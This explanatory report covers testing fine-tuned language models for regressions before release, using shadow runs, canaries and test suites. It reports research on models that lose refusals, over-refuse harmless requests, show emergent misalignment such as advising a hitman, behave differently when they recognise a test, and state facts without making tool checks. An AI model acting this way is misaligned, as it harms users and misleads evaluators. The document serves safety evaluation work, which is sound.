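# Detecting regression in fine-tuned models before release: offline tests and shadow deployment

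## Fine-tuning, regression and the steps before release

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an already trained language model to a particular job. The original model learned from a very large body of text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as a company's own support chats. Somebody then has to decide whether the new version should replace the one that users talk to now. The new version is usually better at the job it was trained for, but it may have become worse at something else, in ability or in safety, without the developer noticing. Regression detection means finding such losses, preferably before users do.

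The calculations throughout this report use an invented company that runs a customer-support assistant on an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the parameters so that anyone can run and retrain it. The assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day. The company has just fine-tuned a new version on its support chats and would like to switch to it. Its test suite has 1,000 items, each a customer message with a standard for an acceptable reply. The version in service gives acceptable replies to 800 of them, a score of 80%.

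### What fine-tuning changes

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. The main cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes this as replacing each original weight matrix W with W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are two thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than W. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) has about 131,000 to train, less than 1% as many. Thinking Machines found that adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning on the small and medium datasets typical of this kind of work. One server can also hold several adapters with a single copy of the base model,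 so running an old and a new version side by side takes little extra memory.

The developer also chooses what the model learns from. In supervised fine-tuning it learns to reproduce example replies, and in preference training it learns from people's judgements of which reply is better. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes two methods of preference training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a second model to predict those judgements, then uses its scores as rewards. Direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on the preferred and rejected replies. Reinforcement learning can also use rewards that a program computes, for instance by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem. Developers often apply several of these methods in sequence, and adapters work with both supervised and reinforcement training.

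Training a model on support chats can change how it performs other tasks because the tasks share weights. An update that improves replies about refunds also alters calculations that the model uses elsewhere. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in four small models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They estimated which internal components mattered most for classifying sentiment, answering questions and translating. Training on one of these tasks generally lowered performance on dissimilar ones, and the loss tended to be larger when the two tasks relied on more of the same components. When they froze the shared components and trained only the rest, some of the lost performance returned. This is fairly good evidence that sharing causes some of the damage, but it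 doesn't explain the rest and may not apply to much larger models.

The size and even the direction of these side effects are hard to predict. In *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026), adapter training on one general chat dataset lowered Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on a set of school mathematics problems by up to 16 percentage points. The same dataset raised the score of another small model, Falcon-H1-0.5B, by up to 10.9 points. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that adapters preserve a model's performance outside the training domain better than full fine-tuning does, but the 16-point loss shows that they don't remove the risk. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, concludes that a change in parameters can alter behaviour anywhere, including on matters with no visible connection to the update. Testing only support questions is therefore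 not enough for the support company.

A lost ability may still be recoverable. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's outward behaviour, which fine-tuning can suppress quickly, from the information inside it, which deteriorated in the paper's experiments only after much longer training. This distinction matters to an engineer choosing a repair, but much less to the release decision, because customers get a bad reply in both cases.

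### Regression, drift and traffic shift

The incumbent is the model version now serving users, and the candidate is the newly fine-tuned version being considered for release. A regression is something the incumbent does acceptably that the candidate does worse. An error that both versions make is a fault but not a regression. A candidate can regress even when its total score equals the incumbent's. If both score 800 out of 1,000, the candidate might have lost 40 items that the incumbent got right and gained 40 others, and the 40 losses could all be about cancelling a contract.

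Behavioural drift is broader than regression and covers any change in how a model responds to the same inputs, for better or worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early measurement of it, and compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. GPT-4 regressed at telling prime from composite numbers, with its accuracy falling from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5 also drifted, but it became much better at the same task.

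Traffic shift is a change in what users send. It can change a model's scores from one month to the next even when the model stays the same, because the questions have become harder or easier. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured such shifts in WildChat, a public collection of real prompts. On a scale where values near 0 mean little resemblance, prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and prompts from different regions 0.05. They then fine-tuned pairs of models, one on prompts from an earlier period or another population and one on prompts from the setting under test, and had GPT-4o pick the better reply. The mismatched model lost 73% of the comparisons on average. This figure is a rate of head-to-head losses, not a fall in accuracy, and a reply can lose to a better one and still be usable.

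People confuse changes in the data with changes in the model partly because engineers often call both "drift", and partly because both can produce the same number on a dashboard. Suppose the support company's conversations are either account questions or billing disputes. The incumbent handles 90% of account questions and 40% of billing disputes acceptably. The candidate is ten percentage points worse on both.

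| Model serving users | Account questions : disputes | Acceptable on account questions | Acceptable on disputes | Acceptable overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 70 : 30 | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| Incumbent, after a price rise | 50 : 50 | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Candidate | 70 : 30 | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Candidate, in a quiet month | 90 : 10 | 80% | 30% | 75% |

A fall from 75% to 65% could mean that the model is unchanged but customers are angrier, or that the model is worse and the customers are the usual ones. The last row shows the more dangerous case, where the company has released a worse model but the overall figure stays the same because the traffic has become easier at the same time.

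The remedy is to compare the two versions on the same requests, or failing that on random halves of the same day's traffic. In the example, the gap is then ten points whatever the mix of requests. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run large services, calls it risky to compare last month's incumbent with this month's candidate, because other things may have changed in between. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that even a simultaneous comparison is made on shifting traffic. If the candidate were worse only on disputes, a test in a month with few disputes would find a small gap, which would widen when the next price rise brought more of them.

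### The usual order of checks

Teams generally test a candidate offline first, then run it on real requests without showing users its output, then serve it to a few users, and finally to all of them. In *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, Alenezi (2026) explains that offline evaluation cannot fully predict behaviour in service, citing an interview study of machine-learning engineers titled "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends much the same sequence, with full deployment only after the team has tested its monitoring and its ability to restore the old version. The steps are ordered by how many people the candidate's mistakes could affect. The case for this order rests more on that reasoning and on engineers' experience than on experiments. Alenezi acknowledges that the research on such practices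 consists mostly of reviews, interviews and reports from single organisations.

**Offline tests** run the candidate model on a fixed set of inputs, away from live users. They show whether it still handles the cases the team already knows about. They are easy to repeat, and failures don't harm users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes their limits. A test suite may be too narrow to include the uses in which the model fails. Its prompts are often handwritten or chosen because they are difficult, so the failure rate on the suite is a poor estimate of the rate among users. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

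The test suite can also be too small to catch rare faults. Suppose the candidate has a fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000. Even if the company had drawn its 1,000 test items at random from real traffic, the suite would have only about a one in ten chance of containing such a case. At 50,000 conversations a day, the fault would reach about five customers daily.

In a **shadow run**, the candidate answers real user requests, but users see only the incumbent's replies. The team can copy requests to the candidate as they arrive, or it can use replay, in which the candidate writes the next reply in a logged conversation given the history so far. Both methods show how the candidate handles real requests, including kinds nobody thought to put in the suite. A day's shadow run on all the company's traffic would contain about five instances of the one-in-10,000 fault, but someone would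 still have to find them among 50,000 replies with no reference answers.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) gives one estimate of how much shadow deployment adds to offline testing. In its experiment with embodied agents (software that controls a body such as a robot's), isolated tests caught 60% of the detected regressions and the shadow stage caught the other 40%. The isolated tests never caught one kind of regression, unstable behaviour when an agent retried a failed action. The ratio depends on how good the isolated tests were, so there is no reason to expect it to hold for a chat assistant, but chat assistants probably also have some faults that appear only under live conditions.

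A shadow run cannot show how users would have responded to the candidate. If the candidate replies to a complaint by asking for the order number, the customer never sees the question, and their next message answers the incumbent. Williams and colleagues accept this limit in their replay method, which regenerates a single turn. In preliminary experiments they simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates of how often a model misbehaves. That result is reassuring for counting bad replies, but less so for a support company, which mainly wants to know whether the conversation solved the customer's problem.

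**A canary release** serves the candidate to a small share of real users and can be rolled back quickly. The team can now see whether customers repeat themselves, give up or ask for a human, but some customers get the bad replies. In Google's example, a defect breaks 20% of the requests the new version handles, so sending it 5% of traffic makes only 1% of all requests fail. For the support company, that means 500 bad conversations a day instead of the 10,000 it would have if it switched everyone at once.

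Because a canary receives only a small share of traffic, it limits how much the team can learn as well as the harm. A 5% canary handles 2,500 conversations a day, so the one-in-10,000 fault would appear about once every four days, and a canary that ended after an afternoon would most likely miss it. A short canary also can't show effects that build up slowly, such as customers learning to distrust the assistant.

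**Full release** is the last step, when the candidate becomes the new incumbent and any remaining fault reaches every user. The team can see how all its users react only at this stage, over months and through changes in traffic that no earlier stage included.

Some teams skip the canary stage. In *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026) describe the shadow run as usually the first step in deployment, after which a team may use a canary or switch over directly. A direct switch is easier to defend for a network traffic classifier, because its input does not depend on its earlier output. In a conversation, the customer's messages depend on the model's earlier replies, so a support assistant that goes straight from shadow run to full release is released before any customer has replied to it. The stages also fail in different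 ways. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) notes that a fix can look strong on a curated test set and still do worse on the long tail of real documents. It proposes using offline evaluation to determine what a team may ship and the live experiment to determine whether the team should ship it.

### Shadow run, canary release and A/B test

People use the terms "shadow run", "canary release" and "A/B test" loosely, and the simplest way to tell them apart is by who receives the candidate's replies. In a shadow run, no user does. AWS's *Shadow tests* documentation describes how this works on Amazon's cloud platform. The system sends a copy of each request to the new version, returns only the production version's response to the calling application, and either logs or discards the new version's response. In a canary release or an A/B test, some users do receive the candidate's replies,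 which can mislead or offend them.

Canary releases and A/B tests therefore look alike. Both split users into two groups and compare them, but a canary is meant to catch regressions, while an A/B test checks a hypothesis about which variant works better. The sources disagree about how far to separate the two, mostly because they stress different aspects. Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", while *Canary Release* (2014), an early practitioners' description of the technique, advises against conflating them. The support company would run a canary to check that the candidate does no harm, and stop it at the first clear sign of trouble. It would run an A/B test to learn whether, say, shorter replies lead more customers to solve their problem without a human agent, and continue until it had enough data to tell.

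A canary release also takes less time than an A/B test. *Canary Release* gives minutes or hours for a canary and days for an A/B test. Those times come from ordinary software, where a typical defect causes a crash or an error code that monitoring detects at once. A language model that misstates a company's refund policy returns no error code, and a customer who believes it may not complain until the refund fails to arrive.

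## What fine-tuning can damage

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing skills, as it did for the small model that lost 16 points in school mathematics after training on general chat. It can also make a model easier to persuade to help with harmful requests, or cause it to refuse harmless ones, misbehave on topics far from the training data, or stop formatting its answers as it did before. A team that tests only for lost skills would miss these problems. Most studies compare a fine-tuned model with the original it came from, not with an incumbent that may itself have been fine-tuned, so their figures can include damage that a company's incumbent and candidate share.

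### General abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of existing abilities when a neural network learns something new. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce error on the training examples. If a model is fine-tuned on support chats that contain no arithmetic, nothing penalises an update that makes its arithmetic worse.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They tested each copy on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). With supervised fine-tuning, gains on the new task consistently came with losses on the old ones. In mathematics, even a small gain came with a sharp drop. On science and tool use, the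 models kept some of their old abilities at first, then lost them rapidly as they approached high accuracy on the new task. A model fine-tuned on support questions may therefore lose much of its general ability during the last few points of improvement.

Published fine-tuned models show similar losses. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested public fine-tunes of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and a few derivatives of two larger ones. The 15 benchmarks covered refusal of harmful requests, refusal to help with cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the average points lost relative to the instruction-tuned original. Negative numbers are improvements.

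| Original model | Fine-tunes tested | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyberattack help | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | −0.7 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | −1.4 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 2.3 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

These averages describe a deliberately selected sample, not public fine-tunes in general. Han and Takahashi began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, filtered them for good documentation and chose a varied set by hand. They included some whose makers had removed refusals on purpose or trained on harmful data. One of the eight Llama-3.2-1B "fine-tunes" is the pretrained model before instruction tuning. Without it, the average loss on cyberattack help drops from 4.8 points to 0.6, and the loss on harmful requests drops from 4.9 to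 3.1. The loss of general ability falls only from 9.5 to 9.0.

General ability is also the only column in which all four families scored lower, so it is probably the most reliable result in the table. The figures for the smallest models are still hard to interpret. The original Llama-3.2-1B scored only 16.9 out of 100 on these benchmarks, so its score had little room to fall. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen's drop from 51.4 to 43.0 is more informative.

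### Weaker refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains no harmful examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) made this widely known. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly did slightly less damage. Malware, fraud and economic harm were among the categories where safety declined most.

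If 50 of the support company's 50,000 daily conversations contained a harmful request, the assistant would give a seriously harmful reply about once a week at Llama-2's original rate, and eight times a day after the Alpaca training. The company's 1,000 support items would not reveal this increase, because none of them contains a harmful request.

Researchers haven't settled on why fine-tuning on harmless examples can degrade safety, and Han and Takahashi's review lists several candidate mechanisms. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, such as an apology or "Sure", which determine whether the model goes on to refuse or help. Nearly all harmless training examples begin by helping, so training on them could shift those tokens. Another is that refusals hold only within a limited region of weight settings, a "safety basin", and even a small update can move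 the model out of it. Whatever the cause, filtering the training data for toxic content doesn't help much, since the examples responsible aren't toxic. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which 100 harmless examples were enough to degrade safety severely.

The two models behind Qi and colleagues' 2023 result are long out of date, but fine-tuning has shifted newer models in the same direction. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the same two collections, five times each with different random seeds. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every case. When they instead trained the Llama model on its own answers to the training questions, compliance rose far less, and it fell after one epoch on the self-written Dolly answers. The damage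 seems to come mainly from unfamiliar content or style in the answers, and much less from fine-tuning itself.

Mixing refusal examples into the training data only partly repairs the damage. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, its harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The rate was 21.8% with 250 safety examples added to the data and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the original rate.

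### Over-refusal

Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests, typically ones that share words with dangerous ones. For example, a model may refuse to answer a customer who writes "someone is stealing from my account, how do they do it?" because of the word "stealing", even though the customer wants protection. Refusal examples in the training data can cause this if the developer doesn't balance them with examples of answering harmless requests that sound alarming.

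All four Qwen3-1.7B fine-tunes in Han and Takahashi's sample refused more harmless requests than the original model did, by 20.1 points on average. The worst, a model trained to call software functions, scored 29.7 points lower on answering harmless requests but 18.5 points higher on refusing harmful ones. A team that looked only at the safety score would have called this a success. Grading errors may explain some of the rise in refusals. The sample included function-calling and guardrail models, whose unusual outputs a grader could mistake for refusals, and the three models that graded the replies agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of all items.

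Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones are linked inside the model, but they can be partly separated. Han and Takahashi also built small weight patches meant to restore safety. On the Qwen fine-tunes, one patch raised the score for refusing cyberattack help by 26.8 points but cut the score for answering harmless requests by 21.8. They had made that patch by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, including many alarming-sounding questions. They then rebuilt a milder patch using ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts and tried it on two difficult models. Both models also got better at answering harmless requests.

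For the support company, over-refusal could easily be the more common problem. If 1,000 conversations a day mentioned theft, fraud or hacking, and a 20-point rise in over-refusal carried over to them, the assistant would wrongly turn away 200 more customers a day.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Emergent misalignment is misbehaviour across many topics that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned replies 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. One reply suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies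 about 50% of the time.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the example had explicitly asked for it, say for a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than their content. The misaligned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a refusal benchmark alone would probably miss the problem.

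*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes a mechanism that fits this account, in which bad examples strengthen a persona that the model could already adopt. It found that training on four unrelated kinds of bad data used the same small set of directions in the model's internal activations, which were present before any fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during training cut misaligned replies from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced up to 45.4% misaligned replies. Together, these results are good evidence that the directions cause misalignment, at least in the model tested.

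In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both of two training runs. They also note that the original 20% rate came from eight questions chosen because the answers were striking, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%.

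That would be reassuring for a company with a smaller model, except that the answer depends on what one measures. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 bad datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, among them deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous advice. Their score is the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that the fine-tune used up:

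Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after, so a rise from 50% to 75% scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of general capability, so part of its score may reflect this general decline. Matched models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored near zero.

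Domingues and colleagues also put the usual eight questions to every model. Models fine-tuned on the insecure-code dataset had an average misalignment rate of zero on these questions, but discrimination had risen by 0.18. The zero rate is consistent with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding for smaller models. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The rate indicates the overall amount of misbehaviour fairly well but reveals little about its kind. Each combination had only one training run, so individual scores could shift with another seed.

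The support company has no reason to train on insecure code, but its old chats may include agents who gave wrong advice or talked customers out of refunds they were owed. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which training on incorrect answers written by people rather than a model also caused broad misalignment, although the misalignment mostly appeared alongside incoherent replies. Cleaning the chats is worth the effort, both to keep the model from copying bad answers and to reduce the risk of broader misalignment.

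### Lost habits of format and instruction-following

Fine-tuning teaches a model the format of an answer along with its content, and the model may then use that format for everything else. In an extreme case, Betley and colleagues trained a base model, one without instruction training, on code, and it answered every question with code, including questions about philosophy and boredom. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small models on several tasks, two of which called for one-word or one-letter answers. Some of the resulting models answered safety questions the same way, giving meaningless replies such as "B" that automatic graders often misread as unsafe.

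Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning can miss this damage. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, the share of coherent replies fell in all eight models. Qwen3-8B had the largest drop, 26.5 points on average, while its combined score on science questions, arithmetic and checkable instructions rose by one point. The training sets were deliberately bad, so a well-made set of support chats should do less harm. But the gap between the two measurements would be just as easy to overlook.

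Tool use is probably vulnerable in the same way. Suppose the assistant looks up an order by writing a request in an exact syntax, but the company's saved chats record only what the human agent typed to the customer. Every example then shows an answer about an order without a lookup before it. A model that learns this pattern well will write fluent, polite replies that state a delivery date without checking it.

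### What predicts the damage

The best single predictor of forgetting so far is how far the model's replies have moved from the original's. Shenfeld and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts from the new task:

KL = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability that the original model gives to a reply y, and q(y) is the fine-tuned model's. Suppose the original opens half its replies to refund requests with an apology and half with a question. If the fine-tuned model's split is 60:40, the divergence is about 0.02, and if it is 95:5, the divergence is about 0.83. Computing this does not require testing the old abilities, which is useful because a language model has too many to list.

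In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). For language models, the figure was 71%. KL divergence can serve as an early warning, but it leaves too much unexplained to base a release decision on, and it doesn't show which ability the model has lost.

KL divergence also helps explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies and training makes the successful ones more likely, so the model shifts among replies it might have given anyway. Supervised fine-tuning pulls it towards text written by somebody else, which may be very different from its own. To check this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels for the toy task were closest to the original model. Supervised training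 on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the model ends up from the original, and the training algorithm matters because it influences that distance.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They traced it to training on the model's own current output. Supervised training on correct answers the model wrote once, at the start, still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Having the model write new answers at the start of each epoch removed much of the difference. Both studies used small models and mostly tasks with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence about support chats. They still suggest that supervised training on human agents' transcripts, which most support companies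 would try first, is one of the riskier options.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also affects how much damage fine-tuning does. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) cut Llama models' unsafe replies after harmless fine-tuning from 16% to about 5%, with no loss of usefulness, by choosing better values for the learning rate, batch size and number of steps. They counted unsafe replies by matching keywords, which is a crude method. Qi and colleagues likewise found more damage with higher learning rates and smaller batches. However, although a learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*, the model never performed as well on the new task as it did at the higher rate, even with five times as many epochs.

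Studies disagree about how the number of epochs affects safety. Fraser and colleagues saw harmful compliance rise or stay high as training went on, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw safety worsen in the first two epochs and then generally improve. For emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein report that the damage comes late, and that stopping early avoided any statistically significant misalignment while keeping 93% of the new skill on average. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because their models were still improving at the task after misalignment had begun to appear. The two teams used different models and training settings, and a small amount of misalignment can fail to reach significance, so the question remains open. Without settling the question, a team can save several checkpoints and test each one instead of assuming that the last is the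 best or the worst.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the original model's internal activations on a test question, recorded before any narrow training, could be used to predict how well aligned its answer would be after that training. This might eventually help a team choose its test questions, but it can't yet replace testing the fine-tuned model.

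### How common safety loss is

Studies disagree about how often harmless fine-tuning makes a model less safe. Qi and colleagues and Fraser and colleagues found that safety declined in every combination of model and dataset they tried. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models on five harmless datasets and found an average increase in harmful replies for only one, Llama-3.2-1B. Their two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, and Qwen3-4B, which started out fairly unsafe, improved. Han and Takahashi's sample included 11 small fine-tunes, not counting the pretrained Llama. Eight got worse at refusing harmful requests and three got better, but not all 11 were trained on harmless data.

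Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of safety. Fraser and colleagues counted requests that the model fulfilled. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted replies that a classifier flagged as harmful, and when they applied both measures to the same models, the results did not agree. A model can comply with a request and still produce something harmless. The studies also differ in model size, training settings and choice of checkpoint, and Kim and colleagues' result suggests that training settings alone could turn a large loss of safety into a small one.

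The loss is therefore common enough that a team should test every candidate for it, but its size depends too much on details to predict from published averages. The same is true of the other kinds of damage. The support company would need to run each of the following measurements on both the incumbent and the candidate.

| Damage | What to measure on both versions |
|---|---|
| Lost general abilities | Accuracy on tasks outside customer support that have checkable answers, such as arithmetic, general knowledge and reading |
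| Weaker refusals | Share of harmful requests fulfilled, with a separate figure for each category, such as fraud or malware |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests refused, especially ones that mention theft, hacking or other alarming subjects |
| Broad misbehaviour | Separate rates of deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous advice, on prompts unrelated to support |
| Lost format and instruction-following | Share of replies that obey a stated length, layout or language, and share of coherent replies to off-topic prompts |
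| Lost tool use | Share of cases in which the model makes the necessary tool call, with valid syntax and the right order number |
| Large overall shift | KL divergence from the original model on support prompts, as a reason to test harder |

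## Building the test suite and running it on every candidate

The support company's 1,000 test items cover only customer support, so it needs to add general-ability benchmarks, safety prompts and cases from its past failures. It also has to run every test the same way each time, because a change in the test procedure can affect a score as much as a change in the model.

### What the suite should contain

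Test items for the main task should be as messy as the requests the model will receive. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a system that checks whether a suspicious string in a program is a real password or key. The model could assess the wrong string because a neighbouring one had a more suspicious name. A test set with only one suspicious string per example would have missed this error. A customer support test suite has a similar gap if every item asks one clear question, because real customers paste in old emails and ask about two orders at once.

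The outcomes recorded in a company's logs are often a poor guide to what the model should have done. Developers close GitHub's alerts for many reasons, such as having replaced the key or needing to unblock their work, so a closed alert is not necessarily a false alarm. Similarly, a support ticket marked "resolved" may belong to a customer who gave up. Someone therefore has to read each conversation and write the standard for a correct reply by hand. These standards also go out of date. If the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a correct reply fails the old standard, and a candidate trained on recent chats appears to have regressed.

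A team can get more tests from the same items with metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that should leave the answer the same, such as adding a typo. *Alteron* (2026) applied the technique to successive versions of text classifiers. In a pilot with nine dataset profiles and three updates, it found regressions that accuracy alone did not show and that were important enough to affect a release.

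The company can use public benchmarks to catch losses of general ability. These are easy to adopt, but some of their questions have leaked and some of their answer keys contain errors.

Safety prompts work best in pairs. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones made by changing a few words, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The harmful questions are needed because a model that answers everything gets a perfect score on the harmless ones. The support company could pair "How do I stop someone stealing from my account?" with "How do I steal from someone's account?" If the candidate refuses both, it refuses too much, and if it helps with both, its refusals are too weak. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the idea with 580 single prompts and a set of longer conversations, and counts partial refusals separately. Because both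 versions of the model can learn well-known public prompts in training, the company should also write its own pairs. It will also need a separate set of harmful requests, since the ones in *XSTest* serve as a check on the harmless questions and don't cover safety in general.

Past failures are the easiest test items to justify because each one has already happened. *GRAFITE* (Lee, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM platform for collecting them. When a user gives a reply a thumbs-down, an expert decides whether the complaint reveals a real fault and, if so, records it as an "issue" with several tests that vary the original request. The variations matter because a team usually fixes a fault by training on examples of it, and the candidate may learn those examples without learning the general rule. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends in a training course that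 the team responsible for an incident write the test for it, which then stays in the suite permanently.

A test case that the incumbent model fails can detect a regression only after a later version passes it and is deployed. A suite made up mostly of such cases would therefore detect improvements well but regressions poorly.

Each item also needs labels for language, user group and conversation length, so the team can score these slices separately. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 items are in Spanish, and the number of acceptable Spanish replies falls from 32 to 24. That lowers the Spanish score by 20 percentage points but the overall score by only 0.8 points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a separate set of tests for users under 18, with scores in six categories. Conversation length matters because a single-message test can't show whether the model remembers an order number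 from six messages earlier. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), multi-turn tests with simulated users found lost context, invented product features and unsupported claims that ordinary software tests had missed.

Small slices give unreliable scores. In Lee and colleagues' demonstration, Llama 4 Maverick passed 63.2% of all tests, compared with 57.9% for Llama 3.3, but the reasoning score fell from 83.3% to 33.3%. The reasoning slice had only six tests, so passes fell from five to two, and more reasoning tests are needed before drawing a conclusion.

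### How a suite loses its value

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models all score about the same on it, close to the highest score any model has reached. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 language benchmarks with an index from 0 to 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the statistical uncertainty of the gap between them. Twenty-nine of the 60 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as high saturation.

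This count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated a benchmark with n items as if it had only √n. For a benchmark of 900 items with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 92%, their method uses 30 items and gives an index of 0.80. Using all 900 items gives an index of 0.001, which falls in the lowest of their five bands. When they recalculated with the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The ranking is therefore a much stronger finding than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

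Saturation is also less of a problem for finding regressions than for ranking the best models. If a model scores 99% on a benchmark, a large drop in its ability will still show up in the score. A slight weakening probably won't, because the model will still be able to answer the easy items. The support company could keep a short saturated benchmark to detect large drops and add harder items to detect smaller ones. When scores on its standard safety tests levelled off, OpenAI replaced them with harder prompts from real use. It dropped two sets of tests for malicious instructions hidden in outside content for the same reason.

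Contamination means that test questions or answers have leaked into the training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public projects, is a well-documented case. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions word for word. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix for one problem.

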